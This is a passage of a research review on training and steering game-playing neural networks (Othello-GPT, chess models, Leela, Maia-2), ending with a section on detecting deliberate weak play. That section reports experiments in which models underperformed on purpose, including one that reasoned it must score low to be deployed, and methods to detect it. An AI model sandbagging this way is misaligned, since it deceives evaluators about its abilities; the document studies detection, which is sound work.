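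The length of training may matter too. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. They used a single sparse autoencoder for all the checkpoints so that each feature kept its meaning. Training mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps. When they added these features to the untrained model, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after training. The share that were correct in any format changed much less, but it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when they continued training for 2,000 more steps.

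Other labels would probably make a difference. Nagar and Tan did not reward their models for describing the board correctly or identifying a threat. In a simplified text-generation task, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that a sparse reward could not teach a model new behaviour, because training can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces. A reward that was accurate and frequent enough could. A solved game could supply such a reward, since minimax can check every position in a written line of play as well as the final move.

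Chess offers some evidence, although its labels come from engines. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained one version of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples that gave only the best move. They trained another on examples that gave the best line of play, four to six moves long counting each player's separately, and the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning and ended up about equally strong, but only the version trained on single moves then wrote reasoning that was inconsistent with the moves it chose.

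Their boards were drawn with text characters, which worked about as well as standard chess notation in early tests. Nagar and Tan's model may therefore have struggled with drawn boards because of its training rather than because language models in general can't read them.

### How chess-trained models handle unfamiliar positions

Chess is too large for a model to memorise, so it is a stronger test of whether training on good moves teaches the game. However, most of the scores depend on Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, rather than on exact values.

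Training on correct moves can raise scores. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on selected games and then with rewards based on Stockfish's analysis. The model rose from near the bottom of their rankings to the top among models that don't use extended reasoning, provided the prompt listed the legal moves. It also got better at listing a piece's legal moves, although the training didn't specifically target that skill.

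In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with a four-billion-parameter model that solved almost no chess puzzles, so reinforcement learning had hardly any correct answers to reward. They therefore first trained the model on explanations of Stockfish's solutions, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote as if it were discovering the solutions itself. The resulting model, C1-4B, scored 40.9% on a set of puzzles, compared with Gemini's 40.8%, and 48.1% after reinforcement learning.

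In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Ethan Tang (2026) questions whether scores like these show an understanding of chess. He trained KinGPT, a small network of 25 million parameters, only on positions paired with their best moves. It found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles from 20 categories, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B on a different sample from the same categories. A model can evidently do well on such puzzles without being able to explain anything.

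He then varied the training positions and tested each version on puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to three moves. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions chose correctly 81.7% of the time on puzzles it had not seen. One trained on positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself scored 2.2%, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. The second version had 54,681 training positions, about 244 times fewer, so the difference in scores could be due to the kind of position, the amount of data, or both.

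The ChessGPT paper reported that telling the model how many moves it needed for checkmate raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. In Tang's tests, the same hint raised accuracy only from 27.9% to 30.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two tests used different puzzles, but a gain that disappears on another set is poor evidence that the model understands the hint.

These checkmate puzzles come closer to having exact answers than most chess tests do, because an engine can prove a short forced mate by checking every defence. But the scoring accepts only moves that bring mate one step closer, so it rejects slower wins.

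In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) changed the test positions instead. They tested general-purpose models, with little or no reasoning, on three kinds of positions, using 500 of each. The table gives the share of illegal moves.

| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening found in at least 1,000 master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
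| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

This is their best evidence, because the rules about legal moves are the same in every position. Claude's rate is partly due to a length limit that cut off 200 of its 500 replies on the random boards. Excluding those replies, the rate was 54.3%. The random boards may also be harder in other ways. For example, a player in check has few legal moves.

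More reasoning helped but did not close the gap. Pleiss and colleagues measured move quality by *centipawn loss*, the fall in Stockfish's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 12 centipawns per move in familiar openings and 299 on random boards. The second figure is hard to interpret because a move that reduces an advantage from 12 pawns to nine counts as a loss of 300 centipawns, even if the position is still winning and its exact value is therefore unchanged.

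A specialised network handled unusual boards far better than the general-purpose models did. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 525 million positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. They excluded every position that could arise only through promotion, such as one with three white queens. The network still made a legal move on 97.2% of test boards with extra pieces of this kind, and on 96.5% of starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back row. Training on good moves can therefore teach a network to follow the rules well beyond its training positions, at least with this much data. Many of the general-purpose models' illegal moves may reflect how little chess they had learned rather than a limit of the method.

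The network's strategy carried over less well than its ability to make legal moves. In standard chess it finished third in a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, but in Chess960 it came fifth. The most extreme boards had up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone black king. On these boards, it made a legal move 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. Mészáros and colleagues describe this as a failure to adapt, though with such an advantage many other moves probably keep the win.

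## Steering a model and checking the result

Training changes a model's weights. Steering changes only its activations, which lets researchers test what a particular piece of internal information does. The basic step is an addition:

h' = h + αd

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, h' is the list after the change, d is a direction (a list of numbers as long as h) and α is the strength of the change. In Othello-GPT, h and d each contain 512 numbers. A negative α pushes the activations in the direction opposite to d.

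Researchers often use the difference between two average activations as d, as Yang and colleagues did. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that they must then choose a layer and a position in the text, and that some pick whichever gives the strongest effect. The weights of a linear probe or the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature can also serve as d. Turning a feature up by α adds α times its direction.

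When researchers steer a model in a board game, they can work out the correct result beforehand, whereas in ordinary text someone has to judge whether a steered reply is more polite or more honest. If they remove a piece from the model's internal representation of the board, the rules determine which moves should now be legal. If they try to improve the model's play, a solver or an engine can grade the moves.

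### Controls for a steering test

A change in the output doesn't prove that a direction represents what the researcher thinks it does. Three controls help rule out other explanations.

- *Random directions.* The researcher repeats the test with random directions of the same length as d. If they work equally well, the effect comes from disturbing the model and not from the concept.
- *Legality after the change.* A strong enough push breaks any model. If the steered model starts making illegal moves, a change in its style of play means little.
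- *Held-out positions.* Researchers usually try many layers and strengths and keep the best combination, which will look good partly by luck. They should choose it on one set of positions and measure its effect on another.

Random directions can also help interpret a failure. Nagar and Tan's turn direction never made their tic-tac-toe model switch players, but very strong pushes along random directions of the same length disrupted its output. The turn direction's failure therefore wasn't due to a push too weak to affect the model.

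Some random directions make a fairer comparison than others. *SteerCheck* (2026), which reviews evidence that steering tests on text are unreliable, builds its comparison direction the same way as the real steering direction but with random signs. It then measures how far the comparison direction still points towards the target.

### Editing one square in Othello-GPT

Suppose again that A1 holds a black disc and B1 and C1 hold white ones, so that Black can play D1. If a researcher changes C1 to black inside the model, playing D1 no longer traps anything along that row, because the disc next to it is now black. Unless another line makes D1 legal, the model should stop predicting it. The model still receives the same list of moves, so a correct new prediction has to come from the edited activations.

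Li and colleagues made such edits with their nonlinear probes. These probes have no single fixed direction for "black disc on C1", so the researchers adjusted the activations in small steps:

h' = h − α ∂L/∂h

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and the derivative ∂L/∂h shows how to change each activation to bring the reading closer. They changed only the activations at the latest move. Activations at earlier moves still carried information about the original board, and the next layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit at each layer until the last.

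To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the edited board and took the same number of the model's most probable moves. They then counted the illegal moves in the model's list and the legal moves missing from it. Because the two lists are equally long, each illegal move displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. The table gives the average number of errors per position. For "No edit", they compared the model's ordinary predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

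| Edit | Researchers | No edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit a board after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |
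| Undo one of the latest flips | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

An imperfect prediction contains at least two errors, so an average of 0.12 errors means at most 6% of the edits led to an imperfect prediction. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 reachable boards and 1,000 that no legal game can produce. The edits worked at least as well on the unreachable boards, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

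Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustments with one addition per layer, using the directions their linear probes found for "mine", "yours" and "empty". This worked about as well as the older method for changing a disc's colour and better for erasing a disc, where the older method left 0.11 errors. Subtracting the direction for "just flipped" was less reliable, removing about 70% of the errors, so this direction affects the predictions but doesn't fully control the square.

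Both teams compared their edits with no edit, not with edits in random directions. This weakness matters less here than in most steering experiments, because a random edit is very unlikely to make the model produce exactly the legal moves of one chosen board.

### Edits that change more than one square

Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new copy of the network on five million random games and found that editing a single layer could be enough to make its predictions fit the changed board. In one example, Baldwin changed the colour of two discs after layer 4. The newly illegal moves disappeared from the predictions, and the newly legal ones became about as probable as the rest. Baldwin calls such edits near perfect but acknowledges that the work needs more rigorous measurement. The paper gives examples instead of an average error, so its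 result can't go in the table beside the other two.

In one of Baldwin's failures, changing A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but the model gave the legal move B4 a low probability. The probes showed that the edit had also turned B2 black, because the directions for A1 and B2 overlap. The model's predictions were correct for a board with both changes. The model itself may store the two squares in overlapping directions, or the probe may have learned to use B2 as a clue to A1, because neighbouring discs often have the same colour.

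Baldwin also replaced the whole board at once, by working backwards from the probe to calculate a full set of 512 activations for a board from another game and overwriting the model's own. In about 28,000 tests, the replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6. If Baldwin replaced the board too early, later layers mostly restored the original from the list of moves. Replacing it too late meant that the new activations lacked information the model had already computed about legal moves.

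A final test shows that an accurate probe may still give a poor steering direction. Baldwin trained another network on games whose players each favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time. Probes identified a player's favourite corner with up to 99% accuracy. Steering along the probe's direction could change the model's first choice of move, but its previous first choice remained more probable than the other legal moves. Stronger steering made all moves about equally likely, legal or not. The steering also disturbed the model's internal representation of the board. Probes on the original network, which had never seen players with a favourite corner, could identify the corner 93% of the time from the position of the discs. Much of the probe's accuracy may therefore have come from the board rather than a separate representation of the player.

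### Steering a language model at tic-tac-toe

The Othello edits change which board a model represents. In a hackathon project described in a 2025 blog post, a developer tried to steer a general-purpose language model, Llama 3.1 8B, into playing better. A much smaller network, called the steerer, learned to adjust 20 of Llama's sparse autoencoder features while Llama's weights stayed fixed.

1. The steerer received the tic-tac-toe board.
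2. It output 20 numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, one for each feature.
3. Llama chose a move for O with its features turned up or down by those amounts.
4. A minimax program graded the move, and the steerer received a reward.

The reward was +10 for an optimal move, −2 for a legal move that was not optimal, −5 for an illegal move and −10 for an answer the program couldn't read. Training took about 200,000 steps.

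The developer then tested Llama with and without the steerer, in 500 games each. Llama always moved second, as O, against a perfect opponent. It drew 64 games (12.8%) without steering and 96 (19.2%) with it. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But O can always draw with perfect play, so Llama still made at least one losing mistake in about four out of five steered games.

Some of the moves in these games were not Llama's. If it gave three illegal moves in a row, the program played a random move instead. This fallback came into use in 17.7% of cases without steering and 19.6% with it. The developer does not specify whether these are percentages of moves or of games. If they are percentages of moves and the failures were spread evenly, the chance that four moves by O would include at least one random move is

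1 − (1 − 0.177)⁴ ≈ 54%

without steering and about 58% with it. O makes four moves in every drawn game. The share of draws that include a random move would be lower, because random moves often lose.

Both versions needed the fallback about equally often, so it probably doesn't explain the increase in draws. This also suggests that steering did not help Llama follow the rules. With the fallback, however, a draw no longer proves that Llama found four optimal moves. Nagar and Tan counted an illegal move as a loss, and under that rule both draw rates would probably have been lower.

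The choice of features is a more serious problem for the claim. The autoencoder has thousands of features, too many for the steerer to search in the time available, so the developer selected 20 that respond strongly to the numbers 1 to 9, which are also the names of the squares. In one position where O had to play 7 to avoid losing, the steerer strongly turned up a feature related to the number seven.

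The steerer can see the board and earns reward for optimal moves, so it could learn the right move itself and use the number features to make Llama name it. The extra draws would then reflect the steerer's knowledge of tic-tac-toe rather than a hidden ability in Llama. The experiment can't show that Llama has a feature for threats or forks, because the steerer could not adjust any features chosen for strategy. It does suggest that the number features influence which square Llama names, although some of the features the steerer adjusted most had no obvious connection with a square.

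Three further tests would make the result easier to interpret. The developer could let a network like the steerer choose moves directly, to see how much it had learned about the game. Steering 20 random features would show whether the number features matter. The steerer practised against the same kind of perfect opponent that it met in the test, so it may have learned only the best replies in familiar positions. Keeping some positions out of training would show whether it had learned more than that. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) later applied the same method to training on human preferences.

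### Removing a piece and adding skill in chess

The Othello-GPT edits worked on a model trained on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results with the same methods on the model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that this model had seen too few games, and therefore trained 8-layer and 16-layer networks on 16 million human chess games to predict the next character of each game's written record. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

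Karvonen first tested whether the networks use their internal boards. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square. He then sampled five moves from the network and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the larger network's share of legal moves on that board from 40.5% to 92.0%.

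This is a weaker test than the one in Othello because it doesn't compare the full set of legal moves. A network that only avoided moving the deleted piece would pass most of the time. However, there is evidence that the tested network also treated the square as empty. After the edit, 14.6% of its moves were illegal on the original board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the edited one. So at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving another piece onto its square.

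The edits had side effects. Deleting a pawn on c2, for example, made the positions of the other pawns less distinct in the probe's reading. Single-layer edits to the smaller network succeeded between 7.7% and 85.5% of the time, depending on the layer. When Karvonen searched for an edit strength that worked for each individual position, about 98% of the moves were legal. He treats this as an upper limit because the search requires knowing the right answer in advance.

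His second experiment changed how well the networks played. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a skill direction. The networks then played Stockfish at its lowest level, with 5,000 games for each result. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the score as a percentage, counting a draw as half a win.

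| Network and starting position | No steering | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The largest gain raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%, but steering added only a few points from the normal starting position. Karvonen's explanation is that the networks predict what the players in a given game would do, and 20 random moves look like weak play. A probe for playing strength classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with these random moves as low skill. On this account, steering stops the network from imitating weak players and doesn't teach it anything. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses feature steering to study similar imitation in a chess model that predicts the moves of players at different levels.

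The gains are better evidence than the losses, because almost any disturbance can make a player worse. A comparison with random directions would be needed to show that the fall from 69.6% to 11.9% came from removing skill in particular. Karvonen did check that the steered networks still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, so they had not simply broken down.

None of these scores is based on exact values. The opponent was an engine on a weak setting, roughly as strong as a club player, and Stockfish's evaluation decided any game unfinished after 90 turns. A network could score more points by making fewer mistakes or by setting better traps for a weak opponent. If the games started from endgames with at most seven pieces, a researcher could measure the value lost on every move.

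### When Leela finds the right move and rejects it

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with search. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that the network looks ahead even without the search, by representing later moves of a winning line while it chooses the first. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) investigates why the network sometimes fails to play the move that this look-ahead supports.

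Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's output stage to the activations at each of its 15 layers to see which move it would output if it stopped there. In some puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an intermediate layer had the right solution and the final output did not. With so many layers, one could be right by luck, but in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles the solution remained until the last component of the final layer.

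The look-ahead also seemed to work normally. Probes could read the third move of the winning line, counting both players' moves, in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. The researchers also cut a single connection that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, this changed the correct move's probability more than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same component at once. The network's second output, which predicts the result of the game, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97.0% of cases.

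The rejected moves had something in common. In a set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers preferred safe play, and they measured this with the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety:

Δc = the sum of π(m) × [c(s') − c(s)] over all legal moves m

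π(m) is the probability a layer gives move m, c(s) is the term's score before the move and c(s') is its score after. If a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 10, then Δc = 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the moving player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference caused the mistakes, the researchers calculated which change in the activations would most increase or decrease Δc, averaged over 10,000 positions from computer games, and used that change as d. None of these positions came from the puzzles. The researchers chose the strength of the push using a random half of 10,000 other puzzles, then measured the result on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits.

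The best setting, applied at layer 13, made the network respond less to the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With one fixed strength for the whole set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which was not used to choose the setting.

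Sandmann and colleagues put 50 random directions through the same selection process, and the safety directions clearly outperformed the random directions' average. This rules out the explanation that any push of the right size would help. A simpler preference for forcing moves could still explain the improvement, because almost every forgotten solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each of Stockfish's terms was associated with such moves. The association explained part of the improvement, but three of the four safety terms worked better than it predicted. Safe play is therefore a plausible but probably incomplete explanation for the rejected moves.

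Steering may work at a layer other than the one where the problem arises. Steering at layer 2 raised the share of puzzles solved to 92.1%, almost as high as steering at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, about three quarters of the improvement in the correct move's odds still appeared only in the final layer. Steering at layer 2 therefore seems to have weakened the later rejection of the correct move rather than produced a better solution.

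The puzzle answers are also less exact than those of a solved game. In 45.6% of the collection, the winning line ends in checkmate, which a program can confirm by checking every defence. In the rest, an engine judged the alternatives to the solution much worse, but some of them may still win. A network that rejects the puzzle's solution might therefore play another winning move and still be scored as a failure.

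### Side effects inside and outside the game

An exact reference can reveal mistakes that a judge would probably overlook. After Baldwin's edit to A1, the model could still propose a legal move that gave no sign that B2 had also changed. Only a comparison with the complete list of legal moves revealed the error. Similarly, a judge who checked whether Leela played more boldly after steering might have counted many of the 129 lost puzzles as successes.

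These checks cover only the game. This is not a limitation for Othello-GPT, which only predicts Othello moves, but Llama also writes code and answers medical questions. The tic-tac-toe experiment scored only the games, so a steerer that turned up the feature for seven could have damaged Llama's arithmetic without losing any reward.

Studies of ordinary language tasks suggest that such side effects are common. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered three models with five methods and measured the effect on safety-related behaviour that the steering was not meant to change. This behaviour got worse in 515 of 990 measurements, improved in 343 and stayed the same in 132. The harmful changes made up 52% of the measurements but 84.3% of the sum of squared changes, so they were typically larger than the improvements.

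*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures these effects by steering one behaviour at increasing strengths and fitting a line to the scores for each of the others. The slope shows how much that behaviour changes as the steering gets stronger. The scores come from a judge, so they carry the uncertainty that solved games avoid. The paper also notes that a side effect can appear only if the test gives the behaviour a chance to occur. A tic-tac-toe prompt gives a model no chance to flatter a user or agree to a dangerous request, so even perfect play would not show whether steering had changed those behaviours.

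## Detecting deliberate weak play

Suppose X opens a game of tic-tac-toe in a corner and a language model, playing O, replies on an edge. Only the centre would have kept the draw, so the model has lost 1 in value. The model may not have known that it needed the centre, it may have known and named another square by mistake, or it may have chosen to lose. The exact value of the move is the same in all three cases, so researchers who suspect sandbagging need other evidence.

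| Evidence | The model lacks the knowledge | It fails to use the knowledge | It plays badly on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play under other prompts | Weak under all of them | Often better with clearer instructions | Better when a good result has no cost |
| Pattern of errors | Near chance, or a fixed bad habit | Right analysis, wrong move | May avoid the best move more often than chance |
| Internal knowledge | Missing | Present | Present |
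| A small change to the model | Little improvement | Large improvement | Large improvement |

If researchers find the relevant knowledge inside a model, or restore good play with a small change, they have evidence that ignorance does not explain its weak play. They still cannot tell whether the model fails to use its knowledge or deliberately withholds it. To test for intent, they have to change the model's reasons for playing well and see whether its play changes too.

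### Giving a model a reason to fail

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes two experiments of this kind outside games. In one, the prompt told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model clearly knew the answers, because it readily gave them under other instructions, but it was following an order when it answered wrongly.

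In the other experiment, the prompt gave the model the goal of advancing mathematical research and added that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse with this addition and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is closer to sandbagging, because the prompt gave the model a reason to fail without telling it to.

Researchers could test for deliberate weak play in a solved game by giving a model the same positions twice, changing only the consequence of a high score, and comparing the value lost per move. Because the positions are identical, differences in difficulty couldn't explain the result. Researchers would also need a version with an equally long but harmless consequence, in case any extra text makes the model play worse.

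### Scores below chance

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried a method that clinical psychologists use to detect people who fake an impairment. On a test with two options per question, someone who knows nothing should get about half the answers right. A person who scores far below half probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

The same reasoning applies to moves. If pᵢ is the share of legal moves that are optimal in position i, a player who moves at random fails to find an optimal move in any of n positions with probability

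(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If half the legal moves are optimal in each of 20 positions, a player who picks legal moves uniformly at random has a (1/2)²⁰ chance of choosing a suboptimal move in all 20, which is less than one in a million. Researchers have to leave out positions where every legal move is optimal, since a player can't choose a suboptimal move there.

A very low score still isn't proof of deliberate failure, because ignorant players don't always move at random. In Dots and Boxes, a player that completes a box whenever it can would score zero on positions where the right move is to leave one, without knowing any of the right answers. Cacioli likewise treats a score below chance as compatible with deliberate avoidance but not proof of it, since quirks in how a model handles the options could also produce such a score.

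Cacioli told three small models to underperform deliberately on 2,000 ten-option questions from four subjects. None scored below the 10% expected from guessing in any subject. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly gave the same answers as before. Llama-3-8B did get worse, falling from 49% to 30% in economics, for example, but largely because it favoured the options labelled E and F. When told to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%. These two models could therefore avoid right answers, but didn't do so when given a general instruction to underperform.

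In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli moved every option to a different letter. When prompted to sandbag, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the change and 49.9% after it. It got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it was answering normally. The preference for E was a general tendency, not a fixed rule, since Llama chose the same letter before and after the change on only 37.3% of questions.

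Researchers could test whether a model favors a particular square regardless of the position by rotating the board. The optimal moves rotate with it, so a model that keeps choosing the top-left square is not responding to the position. But the small models in *Legal Is Not Good* also seemed to choose actions by their place in the list, without being told to play badly. A change from the model's usual pattern is therefore better evidence of deliberate weak play than the pattern itself. Looking for such a change would still miss a model capable enough to copy a weaker player's mistakes.

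### Knowledge that does not reach the move

Language models often fail to act on their own correct reasoning, even when nothing suggests that the failure is deliberate. *ChessQA* (2025) lists sound analysis followed by the wrong final answer as one of four recurring errors that models make on chess problems.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this gap in a game with buttons that give different average rewards. They asked Gemma 2 27B to use a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus for rarely tried buttons. The model was supposed to calculate the scores and press the highest-scoring button, and a program could check both steps.

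The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it still usually pressed the best button among those it had already tried, and it pressed the right one only about a fifth of the time. An evaluator might have concluded from the choices alone that the model didn't understand the algorithm, or suspected sandbagging after seeing correct calculations followed by wrong choices. However, a habit of repeating familiar choices explains the pattern well.

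In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu looked for unused knowledge in models' activations. The models repeatedly played a game in which both players choose A or B at the same time. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the models had to infer from earlier rounds. Linear probes estimated that probability from the activations, and the researchers worked out which choice would score higher if the estimate were right. That choice would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

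This doesn't prove that the models had estimated the opponent's strategy themselves. A simple predictor given the record of earlier rounds did nearly as well as the probe, so the probe may have done some of the counting. But the models had enough information to play better. Acting on the estimates they gave in words would also have given them higher payoffs, and adding the probe's estimate to the prompt did not reliably improve their choices.

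Improvement after training is harder to interpret. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on tic-tac-toe. Its average result against a strong search program rose from −0.95, close to losing every game, to 0. The training may have brought out an existing ability or taught the model to play. To show that the model already had the ability, researchers need to improve its play with a change too small to teach it.

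### Maia-2 and the rating it imitates

*Playing Dumb* provides the most detailed test of unused knowledge in a game. It studies Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the moves of human players. Maia-2 receives the position and the two players' ratings, grouped into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Changing only the ratings can change its prediction for the same position from a beginner's blunder to an expert's best move.

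The researchers collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting but plays the best move from some higher setting upward. Stockfish supplied the best moves, and a blunder was a move that cut the estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. These are engine judgements, so some of the blunders may not have changed the position's exact value.

The labels for concepts the network might have learned are more exact. The researchers defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board. Of these, 128 record whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, open files and danger to the king. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated move correctly handled at least one concept that the low-rated move did not.

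Linear probes classified concepts as present or absent with about 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy barely changed across the 11 rating settings, with a standard deviation that averaged 0.57 percentage points per concept. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% at the lowest, so the network represents the concepts similarly at both.

This stability is partly built into Maia-2. One part of the network processes the board before the rating has any effect, so it may already contain information about attackers and defenders. A probe can also detect that a knight is attacked even if the network doesn't represent that the attack matters. The probes therefore rule out a large loss of information about the board at low ratings, but they don't show that Maia-2 can use that information to choose a good response.

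### Recovering the best move

The researchers then tested whether the same activations could lead to better moves. They retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of the network's weights. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions.

In a second test, they left the weights unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each concept, then steered the network by multiplying the activations of up to 20 of these features by a factor between 2 and 20. They chose the settings on training positions and measured the results on others. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random features. The table gives the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

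| Rating imitated | No change | Random features | Concept features | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The first figure is low because the researchers selected positions that the lowest setting gets wrong, but the improvement is still large. The comparison with random features shows that it did not come from just disturbing the network. Probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point after steering, so steering seems to have affected how Maia-2 used the concepts more than whether it represented them.

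The retrained output layer produced the larger gain, but under easier conditions. Each version was trained and tested on positions where the best move dealt with one particular concept. For example, one layer was trained and tested only on positions where the right move was to rescue an attacked piece. On positions selected for other concepts, the retrained layers usually did worse than the original. The 82.8% therefore shows what Maia-2's activations can support when the relevant concept is known in advance, which it isn't when Maia-2 plays a game.

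A further test makes it less likely that the new layer learned everything from the examples. The researchers trained it only on activations from the highest rating setting and then used it at the lowest, where it still found the best move 80.0% of the time. The information that leads to good moves at a high rating must therefore be present in a very similar form at a low one.

### Why imitation is not intent

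Maia-2 isn't sandbagging, although it fits the pattern of a player who knows more than their moves suggest. Its training rewarded accurate predictions of human moves, so if most players rated 1000 would overlook a fork, the correct prediction is that they will overlook it. Training didn't reward the network for appearing weak, and the moves it predicts for low-rated players are no more deliberate than those it predicts for high-rated ones. *Playing Dumb* also cautions that the results don't establish that language models have the same mechanism or that their weak answers are attempts to conceal ability.

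Language models can imitate weak players even when no one specifies a rating, as Karvonen's chess networks seem to have done after 20 random moves. A model that plays badly after a clumsy opening may therefore be continuing the game in the same style. Researchers should test the same position without the earlier moves before treating the bad play as evidence of sandbagging.

A sandbagging model might use the same mechanism as Maia-2, for example by deciding to hide its ability and then imitating a beginner. Its concept probes would still be accurate, and steering might still improve its moves. The only difference from Maia-2 would be the decision to imitate, which these tests don't measure.

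### Deeper layers at higher ratings

The rating setting also changes how such a network arrives at a move. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined this in the newer Maia-3, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much the network's score for a move changed. The average depth of the heads that mattered is

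depth = (sum of layer number × effect of that layer's heads) / (sum of all effects)

If the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have an effect of 1, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3 while layer 2 stays the same, the average becomes 4.

Litman applied this to forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once, in positions where Maia-3 preferred the fork at every rating tested. The average depth increased at each of the 18 steps from a rating of 700 to 2500, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. For knight forks, one head in an early layer kept a roughly constant effect, while two later heads became four to eight times as influential.

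Greater confidence in good moves can't fully explain this. The network's top-ranked blunders in the same positions became less likely as the rating rose, yet their average depth also increased, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. The shifts were similar for puzzles with mates in one, two and three moves, so deeper layers don't simply correspond to looking further ahead.

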